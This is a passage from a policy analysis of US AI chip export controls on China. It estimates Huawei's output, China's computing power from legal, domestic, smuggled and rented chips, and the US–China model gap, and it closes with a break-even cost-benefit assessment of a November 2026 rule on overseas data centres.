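| Foreign companies' sales in China | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Huawei's share of the Chinese market | 40% | 80% |
| Nvidia's worldwide output | 10 | 23 |
| Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's | 4.0% | 3.5% |
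| Gap between Huawei and Nvidia | 9.6 | 22.2 |

Huawei doubles its sales and market share, but Nvidia's output grows even faster. Chinese customers get no more total computing power than before, because Huawei has only replaced the foreign chips they lost.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, just under 4% of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia. Even at the extremes of the uncertainty ranges, that figure would reach only 6%. McGuire, who argues for keeping the controls, assumed in December 2025 that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, and still found its output falling from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. According to 田's *美禁令催出「中國版輝達」？*, Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to supply 86% of China's AI chips by 2030, up from less than half in 2025. That forecast could come true even if Epoch AI is right about total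 output.

In the net-benefit sum, Huawei's home market share matters mainly for *L*, because it affects what Nvidia could still sell in China. Huawei's output and chip quality matter for *V*.

### Whether China would have built its own chips anyway

China's drive for self-sufficiency began long before the October 2022 rules. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and in 2015 launched Made in China 2025, its programme to lead in high-tech manufacturing. Huawei released the first version of CANN in 2018. The controls therefore did not cause all of the Chinese chip industry's growth since 2022.

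But there were controls before 2022 too. BIS added Huawei to the Entity List in 2019 and cut it off from TSMC in 2020, so some of the Chinese investment in 2021 was a response to American pressure. Someone assessing only the 2022 rules should treat that investment as part of the counterfactual, while someone assessing all US chip controls should count it as an effect of them.

There is some evidence that later controls strengthened China's drive towards domestic chips. After the United States stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, Chinese officials began pushing companies to use domestic chips, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. When Washington approved the more powerful H200 that December, Beijing did not let companies return freely to Nvidia, and by mid-2026 the H200 made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. After the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres, orders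 for the Ascend 950DT surged and some buyers had to wait about a year, 聯合新聞網 reports. Tencent's president said the rule would hurt Chinese AI in the short term but speed up domestic alternatives, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT*.

A surge in orders doesn't necessarily increase production, however. In any one year:

Huawei's output = the smallest of (orders, processors available, memory available)

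Suppose Huawei has enough memory for 1.5 million chips and plenty of processors. If a control raises orders from 1.8 million to 3 million, Huawei still makes 1.5 million chips, and its customers only wait longer and pay more. If the control instead raises orders from 1 million to 3 million, Huawei makes half a million more chips. The effect depends on how many customers would leave Huawei if they could buy Nvidia's chips freely. Epoch AI notes that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can get it, so free sales of Blackwell chips might well push Huawei's orders below its capacity. Allowing only a few H200s probably wouldn't, because Huawei can't meet demand even at home.

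Over several years, a long queue of customers can lead to more production. Higher prices and reliable customers make it safer for SMIC to build factories and for Huawei to invest in its suppliers. A Huawei-backed start-up has built a prototype of an advanced deep-ultraviolet lithography machine, though analysts think it will take several years to match ASML's production standard. Other growth has little to do with chip controls. CXMT made a profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, mainly because a worldwide memory shortage raised prices, and it can use that money to expand HBM production.

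Unlike a ban on chip sales, controls on chipmaking tools and memory reduce what Huawei can make, although both give Chinese firms a reason to develop substitutes. If Huawei could legally buy Samsung's high-bandwidth memory, it would probably make far more chips in 2026, but fewer of them would be fully Chinese. A control can therefore make China's chip industry more self-sufficient while reducing its output.

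An assessor should estimate the effect of the ban on selling Nvidia's chips separately from the effect of the restrictions on tools, memory and foreign factories, although public debate often treats them as one policy. McGuire takes Huawei's low output as evidence that the controls are working, but the shortages he describes come mostly from the other restrictions, so they are weaker evidence for the chip ban. Huang's complaint that Washington has handed a $50 billion market to Huawei applies only to the chip ban. The two effects should also appear at different times. Lost access to memory chips limits Huawei's output now, whereas any factories that the chip ban encourages SMIC and CXMT to build will add little before about 2028.

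## Measuring the effect on the rival's computing power and AI models

Chinese AI developers get computing power from Huawei chips, Nvidia chips they bought legally, smuggled chips, and chips they rent in other countries. To estimate how far the controls have slowed Chinese AI, an assessor has to add up the computing power from these sources, compare the total with what it would have been without the controls, and work out how much the missing computing power affects the models.

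### Four sources of computing power

One of the fullest public counts is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026. Its author, Aqib Zakaria, converted each type of chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. His results, in millions of H100-equivalents, were:

| Source | Estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.46 | 0.40–0.57 |
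| Chinese-made chips | 0.90 | 0.56–1.10 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 | 0.19–1.35 |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1.03 | 0.60–1.80 |
| Total | 2.8 | 1.8–4.8 |

The low and high ends of the total's range match the sums of the four low figures and the four high ones. That range is too wide unless all four estimates err in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and the usual method of taking the square root of the sum of the squared errors narrows the range to about 2.2–4.0 million. But the errors may not be independent, because a chip that left a Malaysian data centre for China could appear in both of the last two sources.

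Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino instead estimated how much computing power China would need to train and serve its models, and also got roughly 2.8 million. The ranges are so wide that the agreement could be partly luck.

The H100-equivalent is a better measure of capacity for training than for serving users. Chinese firms bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because an H20 does about 15% as much arithmetic as an H100. A chip serving users, however, spends much of its time reading the model from memory, and an H20 reads 4.0 terabytes per second compared with an H100's 3.35. By memory speed, the same H20s equal about 1.8 million H100s, eight times the count based on arithmetic.

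### Chips licensed and chips delivered

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published data on the first source in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* gives the period as December 2025 to May 2026. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so the approved chips would have raised Zakaria's total by nearly a third if they had all shipped.

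Most of the 879,000 chips approved for export to China were probably never delivered. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone to China, Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. Nvidia then booked $2.4 billion of H200 sales to China in the three months to October, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, that is just under 100,000 chips. Nvidia has since stopped all H200 shipments to China, including those that Washington had approved. Counting approvals as deliveries would therefore overstate legal imports several times over.

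The 3.4 million chips requested are an equally poor measure of Chinese demand. A buyer that expects BIS to cut its order has a reason to ask for more than it needs. Alibaba sought about 950,000 chips and got approval for 75,000, while Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD got everything they asked for. An estimate of Nvidia's lost sales based on the 2.5 million rejected chips would probably be much too high.

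### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Criminal cases and press investigations cover nearly 300,000. The rest of the estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling has gone undetected. The 300,000 known H100-equivalents imply a total of 375,000 if investigators have found 80% of the smuggled computing power, or 3 million if they have found 10%, before any allowance for false allegations or chips that never reached China.

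Epoch AI used 25% as its middle value, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave an estimate of about 530,000, which Epoch AI combined with a separate estimate of about 700,000 based on the size of the grey market inside China. The second estimate helps, but it also relies on guesses about the number of sellers and how much each sells.

Zakaria's figure is lower than Epoch AI's mainly because he assumed a different mix of chips. Epoch AI estimates that 466,000 chips were smuggled, compared with his 378,000, but it assumes that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each equivalent to roughly 2.5 H100s. A single new case can also change such estimates substantially. Zakaria raised his figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of a scheme involving about $2.5 billion worth of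 Nvidia technology.

Trade statistics offer a partial check on smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips on that route alone, although customs records can differ for reasons other than smuggling.

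### Rented chips

Rented capacity is the hardest source to measure, because the chips never enter China and cloud companies don't publish who uses them. Zakaria asked the four largest American providers what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms, and none would say. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100-equivalents and an upper bound of 9 million. The upper bound is more than three times Zakaria's estimate for all four sources.

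The narrower estimates are around 1 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (November 2026) puts rented chips in clusters large enough for advanced training at about 1.2 million. According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress estimates 1 million for 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Singh reports that, by the institute's estimate, rented capacity could make up a quarter of China's total at the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

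ChinaTalk put the share at more than a third in April but about a fifth in November. The estimate fell because ChinaTalk had built a new model that gave a larger figure for the rest of the total, not because Chinese firms were renting less. Data centres with likely Chinese tenants in Johor in Malaysia and Batam in Indonesia added about 0.7 million H100-equivalents between January and October.

Chinese firms may have been about to get more computing capacity. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned the applications without acting on them. In early November the American company Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent. Both happened before the new rule on overseas data centres, so an assessor of that rule shouldn't credit it with keeping those chips from Chinese firms.

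### An updated total

Estimates of Chinese production in 2026 also differ. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100-equivalents. In a statement published by the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, David Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate of 62,000 to 160,000 chips of Nvidia's B300 class. At roughly 2.5 H100s each, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents.

Using Epoch AI's figure for Huawei, the total for the end of 2026 would be about 4.2 million H100-equivalents:

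| Source | Millions of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal imports, including the H200s | 0.55 |
| Chinese-made chips | 1.8 |
| Smuggled chips, to the end of 2025 | 0.66 |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1.2 |

This figure leaves out chips smuggled in 2026 and that year's output from Huawei's Chinese competitors. It is close to the Institute for Progress estimate, in which 1 million rented chips are a quarter of the total, implying a total of about 4 million. ChinaTalk's November figures imply a total of roughly 6 million, since 1.2 million is a fifth of the total in those figures.

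Pogled.info's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* reports a Chinese figure of 2,592 exaflops for China's AI computing power at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. If the operations are 16-bit, China's total equals 2.6 million H100s, not far from the table's 3 million inside China. If they are 8-bit, it equals only 1.3 million.

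China's share of the world's AI computing power depends on whether the assessor counts chips by who owns them, where they are or who uses them. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI also found from customs records that about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. Zakaria, who includes rented chips, puts China's share at 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide.

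### How many months behind

Analysts usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models in time, by finding when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score on a set of tests. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports that the Institute for Progress did this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, and found a gap of about 6.5 months. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* cites an Epoch AI estimate of close to seven months, and says DeepSeek put the gap at three to six months when releasing its V4 model. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts it at six to nine months.

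Part of the disagreement comes from when people measure. Suppose each new Chinese model matches an American model from five months earlier, and Chinese developers release one every four months. The gap is five months on release day and almost nine on the day before the next release. To tell whether a control widened the gap, an assessor should compare gaps at the same point in the release cycle or average them over a year.

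Some measures make the gap look smaller than it is. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 reported that the best American model led by only 2.7% in March. The figure comes from Arena, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The American model had 1,503 points and the Chinese one 1,464. Arena's scale resembles the one used for chess players, and its zero point is arbitrary, so a percentage difference has little meaning. On the standard formula for such scales, a lead of 39 points means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time:

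1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

Even this ranking measures which answers people like, and a model can please most users long before it can do the hardest tasks. Heffernan reports that the American and British governments jointly assessed Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, and found it significantly below the newest American models in cyber capabilities. That comparison matters more than a general ranking for a control meant to protect national security.

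All these estimates rely on models that outsiders can test. American companies have stronger models that they haven't released. Carlos Perez, a security specialist at the consultancy TrustedSec, told the Cipher Brief that China also operates non-public models. He thinks the true gap could be smaller or larger than the published one.

### From chips to months

The Institute for Progress found that American developers had about 16 times as much computing power for training as Chinese developers, which would imply a gap of about 13 months. Heffernan reports that distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets Chinese developers close about half of that gap. This leaves the 6.5 months measured in the tests.

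The step from 16 times to 13 months deserves a closer look. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same, it adds 3.25 months:

Gap in months = 3.25 × log₂(computing power ratio)

This means that whatever drives model progress has been growing about 13-fold a year. Chips alone can't explain that, because the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Developers have also put more of their chips into the largest training runs and found algorithms that get more out of each operation. A developer with fewer chips still benefits from better algorithms, which is why a large deficit in chips leads to a lag of fairly few months.

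| US advantage in training compute | Gap without distillation | Gap if distillation recovers half |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 32 times | 16.3 months | 8.1 months |

The ratio is uncertain. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* applies the figure of 16 to all AI computing power, but Heffernan's summary applies it only to training. The Hoover article gives a ratio of seven, which is also the ratio between the two countries' shares of computing power by location (72% and 10%). A ratio of seven gives about nine months before distillation and 4.6 months after.

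An assessor also has to distinguish a delay in computing power from a delay in models. ChinaTalk measures how much later Chinese firms reach a given amount of computing power. At 2.5-fold growth a year, computing power doubles about every nine months, so a control that halved China's supply would set its computing power back by about nine months. According to the table, the same halving would set its models back by only 1.6 to 3.3 months. If the control's aim is a lead in models, *V* in the net-benefit sum should be based on the delay in models.

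### What the gap would have been without the controls

American companies would have had more computing power than Chinese ones even without the controls, because they spend far more, so the 6.5-month gap is not a measure of the controls' effect. Heffernan reports a Goldman Sachs projection that five American technology companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, 7.5 times the roughly $102 billion projected for China's major technology companies.

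Suppose that without the controls, Chinese companies had spent the same amount as they actually did, but had bought the same chips as American companies at the same prices. The American advantage in computing power would have moved towards 7.5 times, which gives a gap of 4.7 months after distillation. The controls would account for about 1.8 months of the 6.5-month gap. But Chinese companies might have spent more if they could have bought better chips. If they had spent twice as much, the ratio would have been about 3.7 and the gap 3.1 months, so the controls would account for about 3.4 months.

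These figures are rough because the spending covers buildings as well as chips, and because the gap in 2026 depends on several earlier years of purchases. The figures also depend on the assumption that distillation always recovers half the gap, which nobody has tested at other ratios. Still, they suggest that the controls' effect on the best models so far is more likely a few months than a year.

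### Distillation, efficient algorithms and open weights

Distillation weakens chip controls because it lets a developer use the results of someone else's training run. It requires a stronger model to copy, though, so a developer that relies on it can stay close behind the leader but will find it hard to overtake. American officials and companies can also try to restrict distillation, so the controls may regain some of the effectiveness they lose to it. Moonshot faced accusations of distilling American models and of training partly on restricted chips in third countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded.

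The controls may also have encouraged Chinese researchers to save computing power. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that after the 2022 rules Chinese research shifted, relative to American research, towards techniques such as compressing models and running them more efficiently. Manufacturers outside China responded similarly to its 2010 rare-earth restrictions by learning to use less of the materials. But American developers can read the same papers, and an efficiency gain that everyone adopts helps China reach a given level of AI capability sooner without closing the gap.

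Some of the efficiency also came from the United States. According to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, records it received from Nvidia show that the company's support helped DeepSeek dramatically improve its R1 model.

Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run and adapt them. Jin and colleagues found that the best of these adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the original release of the same size. Outside developers, using their own chips, therefore add to what Chinese models can do. The study also measured how often developers copied software projects for language models to work on them. Around major American policy events, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project for China-linked projects and by 0.012 for American ones. The rise was clearest around chip controls, but the controls may not have caused it, because Chinese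 policy had promoted open-source software for years and several popular Chinese models came out in the same period.

### Do strong Chinese models show that the controls failed?

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled the best American models, and the company said it had spent only $6 million on training. Many people concluded that the controls had failed. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* makes the same argument about 2026. It says observers once credited the United States with a lead of more than a year, but the lead has shrunk to two or three months "despite stringent export controls". That is well below the other estimates, but even a six-month lead is short for a country with so many more chips.

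Defenders reply that the models ran on American chips. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that DeepSeek's parent company, the investment fund High-Flyer, had built up a stock of chips that only four other Chinese companies, all big technology firms, could match. DeepSeek trained R1 and the earlier V3 on H800s, as Jin and colleagues note. Chinese firms legally bought about 116,000 of these chips under the 2022 rules. R1 is therefore good evidence that the first rules set the wrong threshold, but it provides little evidence about the later ones.

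DeepSeek was typical in using Western hardware. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, looked at 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that more than 90% were trained on Western hardware.

Old stocks are a less convincing explanation for newer models. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found indirect signs that Blackwell chips were used for six leading models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. If he is right, the developers must have rented or smuggled the chips, because Chinese firms have never been able to buy them legally. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another US think tank, concludes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

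Defenders who reply this way concede part of the criticism, because if Chinese developers trained their best models on rented Blackwells, the controls did fail to keep them from using those chips, even though renting was mostly legal. But the two explanations support opposite policies. Tighter controls would add costs and little delay if good models need few advanced chips, whereas closing the remaining routes could add considerable delay if Chinese developers need American chips and keep finding them.

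The most direct evidence would be a record for each leading model of which chips its developer used, how many, for how long, where they were and when someone bought them. Developers rarely publish all of this, though applications for data centre licences may now give BIS some of it. Events over the next year should also help:

| Test | If advanced chips matter little | If Chinese models depend on American chips |
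|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek trains V5 mainly on Huawei chips, as planned for 2027 | V5 arrives on time and keeps the gap at about six months | V5 arrives late or falls further behind |
| Overseas data centres stop serving Chinese developers | The gap hardly changes | The gap widens over the following year |
| Developers that rented most of their chips compete with those that owned them | Both groups progress equally fast | Those that rented fall behind |

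The third test is a difference-in-differences comparison, so it would be less sensitive to anything that affects all Chinese developers, such as faster progress in the United States. All of the tests have confounding factors. Huawei's chips are improving, which would help V5 even if computing power matters a great deal, and a developer that loses chips may distil more, training its models on the answers of American ones. An assessor could check for distillation with new, unpublished tasks, assuming that a distilled model does worse on tasks for which it had no American answers to learn from.

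### Training a model and serving it

A country can train an excellent model and still not have enough chips for everyone who wants to use it. A common approximation shows how quickly serving catches up with training. For a model that uses *N* parameters at a time and learns from *D* tokens (pieces of text):

Operations to train ≈ 6 × N × D

Operations to process one token for a user ≈ 2 × N

Serving has therefore taken as much computing as training by the time users have gone through three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. For a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, that is 90 trillion. A service with 100 million daily users, each using 10,000 tokens a day, processes a trillion tokens a day and reaches that total in 90 days. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 100 million daily users. Serving also depends on memory speed, so this calculation understates the real burden.

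Chinese developers already appear to face this limit. Moonshot nearly ran out of server capacity after releasing Kimi K3 and paused new subscriptions, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. Pogled.info reports that Liu Wenqiang of the China Center for Information Industry Development expects running models to take 85% of China's AI computing capacity. A control could therefore make Chinese companies lose customers and revenue without any visible effect on test scores. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Lower prices and free models must explain much of that gap, though.

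A chip that works well for serving AI models may not be the best one for training them. Blablová and Rahman report that many Chinese teams run finished models on Huawei chips and save their Nvidia chips for training. The H20 is also well suited to serving, so selling H20s to China would do more to spread its AI than to improve its most advanced models.

Open-weight models also make the effect harder to measure. Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded more than 700 million times, according to the Cipher Brief's opinion article, but a company in Texas or Nairobi that runs one uses its own chips. The article argues that the economic benefits of AI come from spreading it through the economy and that China is probably ahead in doing so. Its evidence is stronger for the popularity of Chinese models abroad than for China's ability to run them for users at home, where chips are scarce. An assessor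 should count foreign use separately, because it can extend Chinese influence without using Chinese computing power.

### Military use

There is little public evidence on how the controls affect China's armed forces. DeepSeek has become part of the People's Liberation Army's efforts to modernise its healthcare system, according to a Foundation for Defense of Democracies analysis that The Cipher Brief cites. US intelligence agencies reported in March 2026 that China was deploying autonomous drones quickly and adding swarms to its military doctrine. Neither report shows how many advanced chips these programmes use or whether a lack of chips has delayed any of them.

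The licensing data are also a weak guide. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD received 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%, and all four are now on the Pentagon's list of companies it links to the Chinese military. Only Tencent was on the list when Commerce officials approved the sales, according to Business Today. Being listed also doesn't mean that a company uses its AI chips for military work, and all four have very large civilian businesses.

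The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months has no military value because armed forces take years to absorb new technology. But if each army needs three years to put a model to use, the one that gets it six months later will still be six months behind. The lead disappears only if China's army adopts AI faster than America's, and chip controls do little to prevent that.

Quantity may be a bigger problem for controls aimed at military uses, because some of those uses need few chips. A ministry that wants to analyse satellite images or plan supplies may need only a few thousand, and China has the equivalent of millions. The ministry could also download an open-weight model instead of training one. The controls are more likely to limit military uses that need very large amounts of computing power, such as training the most advanced models or running huge numbers of AI agents for cyber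 operations. For those uses, an assessor can at least ask whether the armed forces would have to compete with Alibaba and ByteDance for scarce chips. The government could order those companies to give up capacity, so the shortage might affect civilian users first.

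## Combining the estimates: a worked assessment of the November 2026 rule

The rule on overseas data centres is only a few weeks old, so any assessment is a forecast. This one covers costs and benefits to the United States alone, up to the end of 2028. It compares the rule with what companies were doing just before it, and it leaves out discounting, which would change the result little over two years. Values without a source are illustrative.

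### How much computing power the rule denies

ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese firms rent about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in clusters large enough for advanced training. The rule will stop only part of this:

Share stopped = share covered × (1 − share licensed) × (1 − share leaked)

According to ChinaTalk, the rule covers nearly all the visible capacity, but the exemption for recommender systems could reduce that coverage. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If BIS interprets "recommender system" loosely, much of that capacity could stay in Chinese use. Leakage is also likely. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that Chinese companies are already exploring access to American and European data centres through local firms with no obvious ties to China.

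Suppose the rule covers 95% of the capacity, BIS licenses 20% of that, and 25% of the rest leaks. The rule then stops 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 57%, of it. A pessimistic case with 60% covered, 40% licensed and 40% leaked gives 22%, and an optimistic case with 98% covered, 5% licensed and 10% leaked gives 84%.

In ChinaTalk's model, each additional 10 percentage points stopped delays China's frontier computing power by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. Taking that as 1.05 months, the central case gives a delay of six months, which matches ChinaTalk's headline estimate. The delay in models is shorter. At 2.5-fold growth a year, six months is a 1.58-fold difference in computing power. With the earlier formula, and distillation recovering half the gap:

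3.25 × log₂(1.58) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.1 months

The delay takes time to build up. Rented chips are a third of China's frontier-usable computing power, so stopping 57% of them removes about 19% of the total now. By the same formula, that sets Chinese models back by only about half a month. The rule therefore delays China less if the decisive moment comes in 2027 than if it comes at the end of 2028.

Reports about individual developers suggest larger effects. Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, cites a source who says that the time between Moonshot's major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 could slip from November to early 2027 or later. But the national gap depends on the best Chinese model, whoever makes it, and some developers rent less than Moonshot does. Zhipu was already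 behind schedule, so the rule can't explain all of its delay.

Some of the capacity might have disappeared without the rule. Since the summer, Nvidia has told foreign cloud companies that future agreements will require at least 51% of their revenue to come from outside China, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*. If this policy would have removed a tenth of the rented capacity anyway, the assessor should attribute about a tenth less delay and lost sales to the rule. But if Nvidia adopted the policy because it expected the rule, the rule partly caused that reduction in capacity. The calculation below makes no adjustment for this policy.

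### What it costs in sales

*Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion. In the same article, Nvidia's Colette Kress says the rule will not affect total revenue, because other customers are waiting for the chips. The two claims are compatible if Jefferies counted only the lost sales and Kress also counted the sales to other customers that would replace them.

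Kress has an interest in reassuring investors, but Nvidia's guidance supports her. On 1 December she said the company had raised its growth forecast for the next financial year from 70% to 75% after accounting for the rule, as 聯合新聞網's *算力有買家、AI 支出未見頂 輝達財務長談資金與供電兩道關卡* reports. Even at that rate, customers wanted more than Nvidia could supply. Most of the large cloud companies that might have served Chinese customers told Nvidia they could give the capacity to other customers.

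The central case therefore assumes no net loss in 2027. Supply may catch up with demand in 2028, so for that year the central case assumes that the rule blocks another $53 billion of orders, the midpoint of the Jefferies range, and that Nvidia can't find other buyers for 5% of them. Nvidia then loses about $2.7 billion in net sales. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's latest gross margin is about 75%, which makes the lost profit $2.0 billion. The high case assumes that Nvidia can't find other buyers for a quarter of $62 billion in blocked orders, perhaps because the AI boom has ended, and loses $11.6 billion in profit.

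These figures leave out any lasting loss of customers. UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China* raises the possibility that Nvidia will lose potential buyers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Such a loss would add little to the figures by 2028 while chips remain scarce, but it could matter over ten years.

### What it adds to the risk of retaliation

China's most obvious retaliation would be to let its suspended ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States return in January 2027. No published model covers that exact ban. The closest is a USGS estimate that losing gallium and germanium together for a year would cost $3.4 billion, with a range of $1.7 billion to $9.0 billion. The estimate omits antimony, which lowers it, but it also assumes a complete halt that traders can't evade, which raises it.

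China was already retaliating against American measures other than the chip rule before November. *China warns of retaliation if US sticks with robot ban* (Lee, 2026) reports that on 30 July China's Commerce Ministry threatened to "resolutely retaliate" if the United States kept its import ban on new Chinese robots and power inverters. Six days later China tightened export controls on drone parts, blacklisted several American organisations and opened its first national security investigation into imports, which covers office printers and copiers. Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026) links these steps to American telecommunications rules and forced-labour sanctions, among other measures.

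The earlier count of past episodes suggested that a major US action raises the chance of a new mineral control by about 36 percentage points. Most of those controls were licence requirements, which are much milder than a ban. The central case assumes a 30% chance of a ban by the end of 2028 without the rule and 50% with it, a rise of 20 points. The low case assumes no rise, and the high case assumes a rise of 50 points.

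Compliance is the smallest cost and the least documented. BIS expects about 100 more licence applications a year, according to ChinaTalk. These would take about 50 hours a year at the half-hour per application that BIS assumed in its 2024 rule, but suppliers must also investigate who uses each data centre. The assessment assumes that compliance will cost $0.2 billion over two years.

### The break-even value of a month

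| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rented capacity stopped | 22% | 57% | 84% | Illustrative |
| Computing power denied, millions of H100-equivalents | 0.26 | 0.68 | 1.0 | ChinaTalk's 1.2 million × share stopped |
| Delay to models by end of 2028, in months | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.6 | ChinaTalk's model and the formula above |
| Net lost sales | $0 | $2.7 billion | $15.5 billion | Jefferies forecast; resale share illustrative |
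| Lost profit | $0 | $2.0 billion | $11.6 billion | Net lost sales × 75% |
| Damage from a ban | $1.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $9.0 billion | USGS |
| Rise in the chance of a ban | 0 points | 20 points | 50 points | Illustrative |
| Enforcement and compliance | $0.1 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.5 billion | Illustrative |

The central cost is the lost profit, the expected damage from retaliation and the compliance cost:

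$2.0 billion + 0.20 × $3.4 billion + $0.2 billion ≈ $2.9 billion

Dividing by 1.1 months gives a break-even value of about $2.6 billion per month of delay. If delaying China's best models by a month is worth more than that to the United States, the rule's benefit exceeds its cost. For scale, the American defence budget is more than $70 billion a month.

The answer also depends on what the rule is for. An official who wants to limit how many AI agents China can run cares more about computing power than test scores. The rule delays China's computing power by six months, so for that purpose it breaks even at about $0.5 billion a month.

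Combining all the favourable values gives a break-even of $60 million per month of model delay, and combining all the unfavourable ones gives over $40 billion. Neither combination is likely, but the range is so wide that the calculation can't determine whether the rule is worthwhile for someone who values a month of delay at, say, $5 billion.

### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time, and leaving the others at their central values, shows which ones deserve more research:

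| Input changed | Break-even per month at its low value | Break-even per month at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Lost profit | $0.8 billion | $11.4 billion |
| Computing power denied | $7.3 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Damage from a ban | $2.3 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Rise in the chance of a ban | $2.0 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Enforcement and compliance | $2.5 billion | $2.9 billion |

Lost profit affects the answer most because its range runs from a continuing chip shortage to a slump. But this ranking depends on how wide the assessor makes each range. If every input changes by 10%, the delay matters most. A 10% shorter delay raises the break-even by 11%, while 10% more lost profit raises it by 7% and 10% more damage from a ban raises it by 2%. Distillation matters as much as enforcement. If American companies could stop it completely, the same loss of chips would delay Chinese models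 by twice as long, and the break-even would halve.

The two retaliation inputs matter more when both are high. If retaliation would do $9 billion of damage and the rule raises its probability by 50 percentage points, the rule has to be worth $6.5 billion before compliance costs ($2.0 billion + 0.5 × $9 billion), or about $6 billion for each month of delay.

Retaliation can also last longer or cover more minerals. The next table keeps the 20-point rise in probability and assumes, where stated, that the damage halves each year as buyers find substitutes. The $20 billion for a wider package is invented because no estimate covers gallium, germanium and the main rare earths together.

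| Retaliation | Damage | Total expected cost of the rule | Break-even per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium and germanium, one year | $3.4 billion | $2.9 billion | $2.6 billion |
| The same, five years, damage halving | $6.6 billion | $3.5 billion | $3.2 billion |
| The same, five years, no adjustment | $17 billion | $5.6 billion | $5.1 billion |
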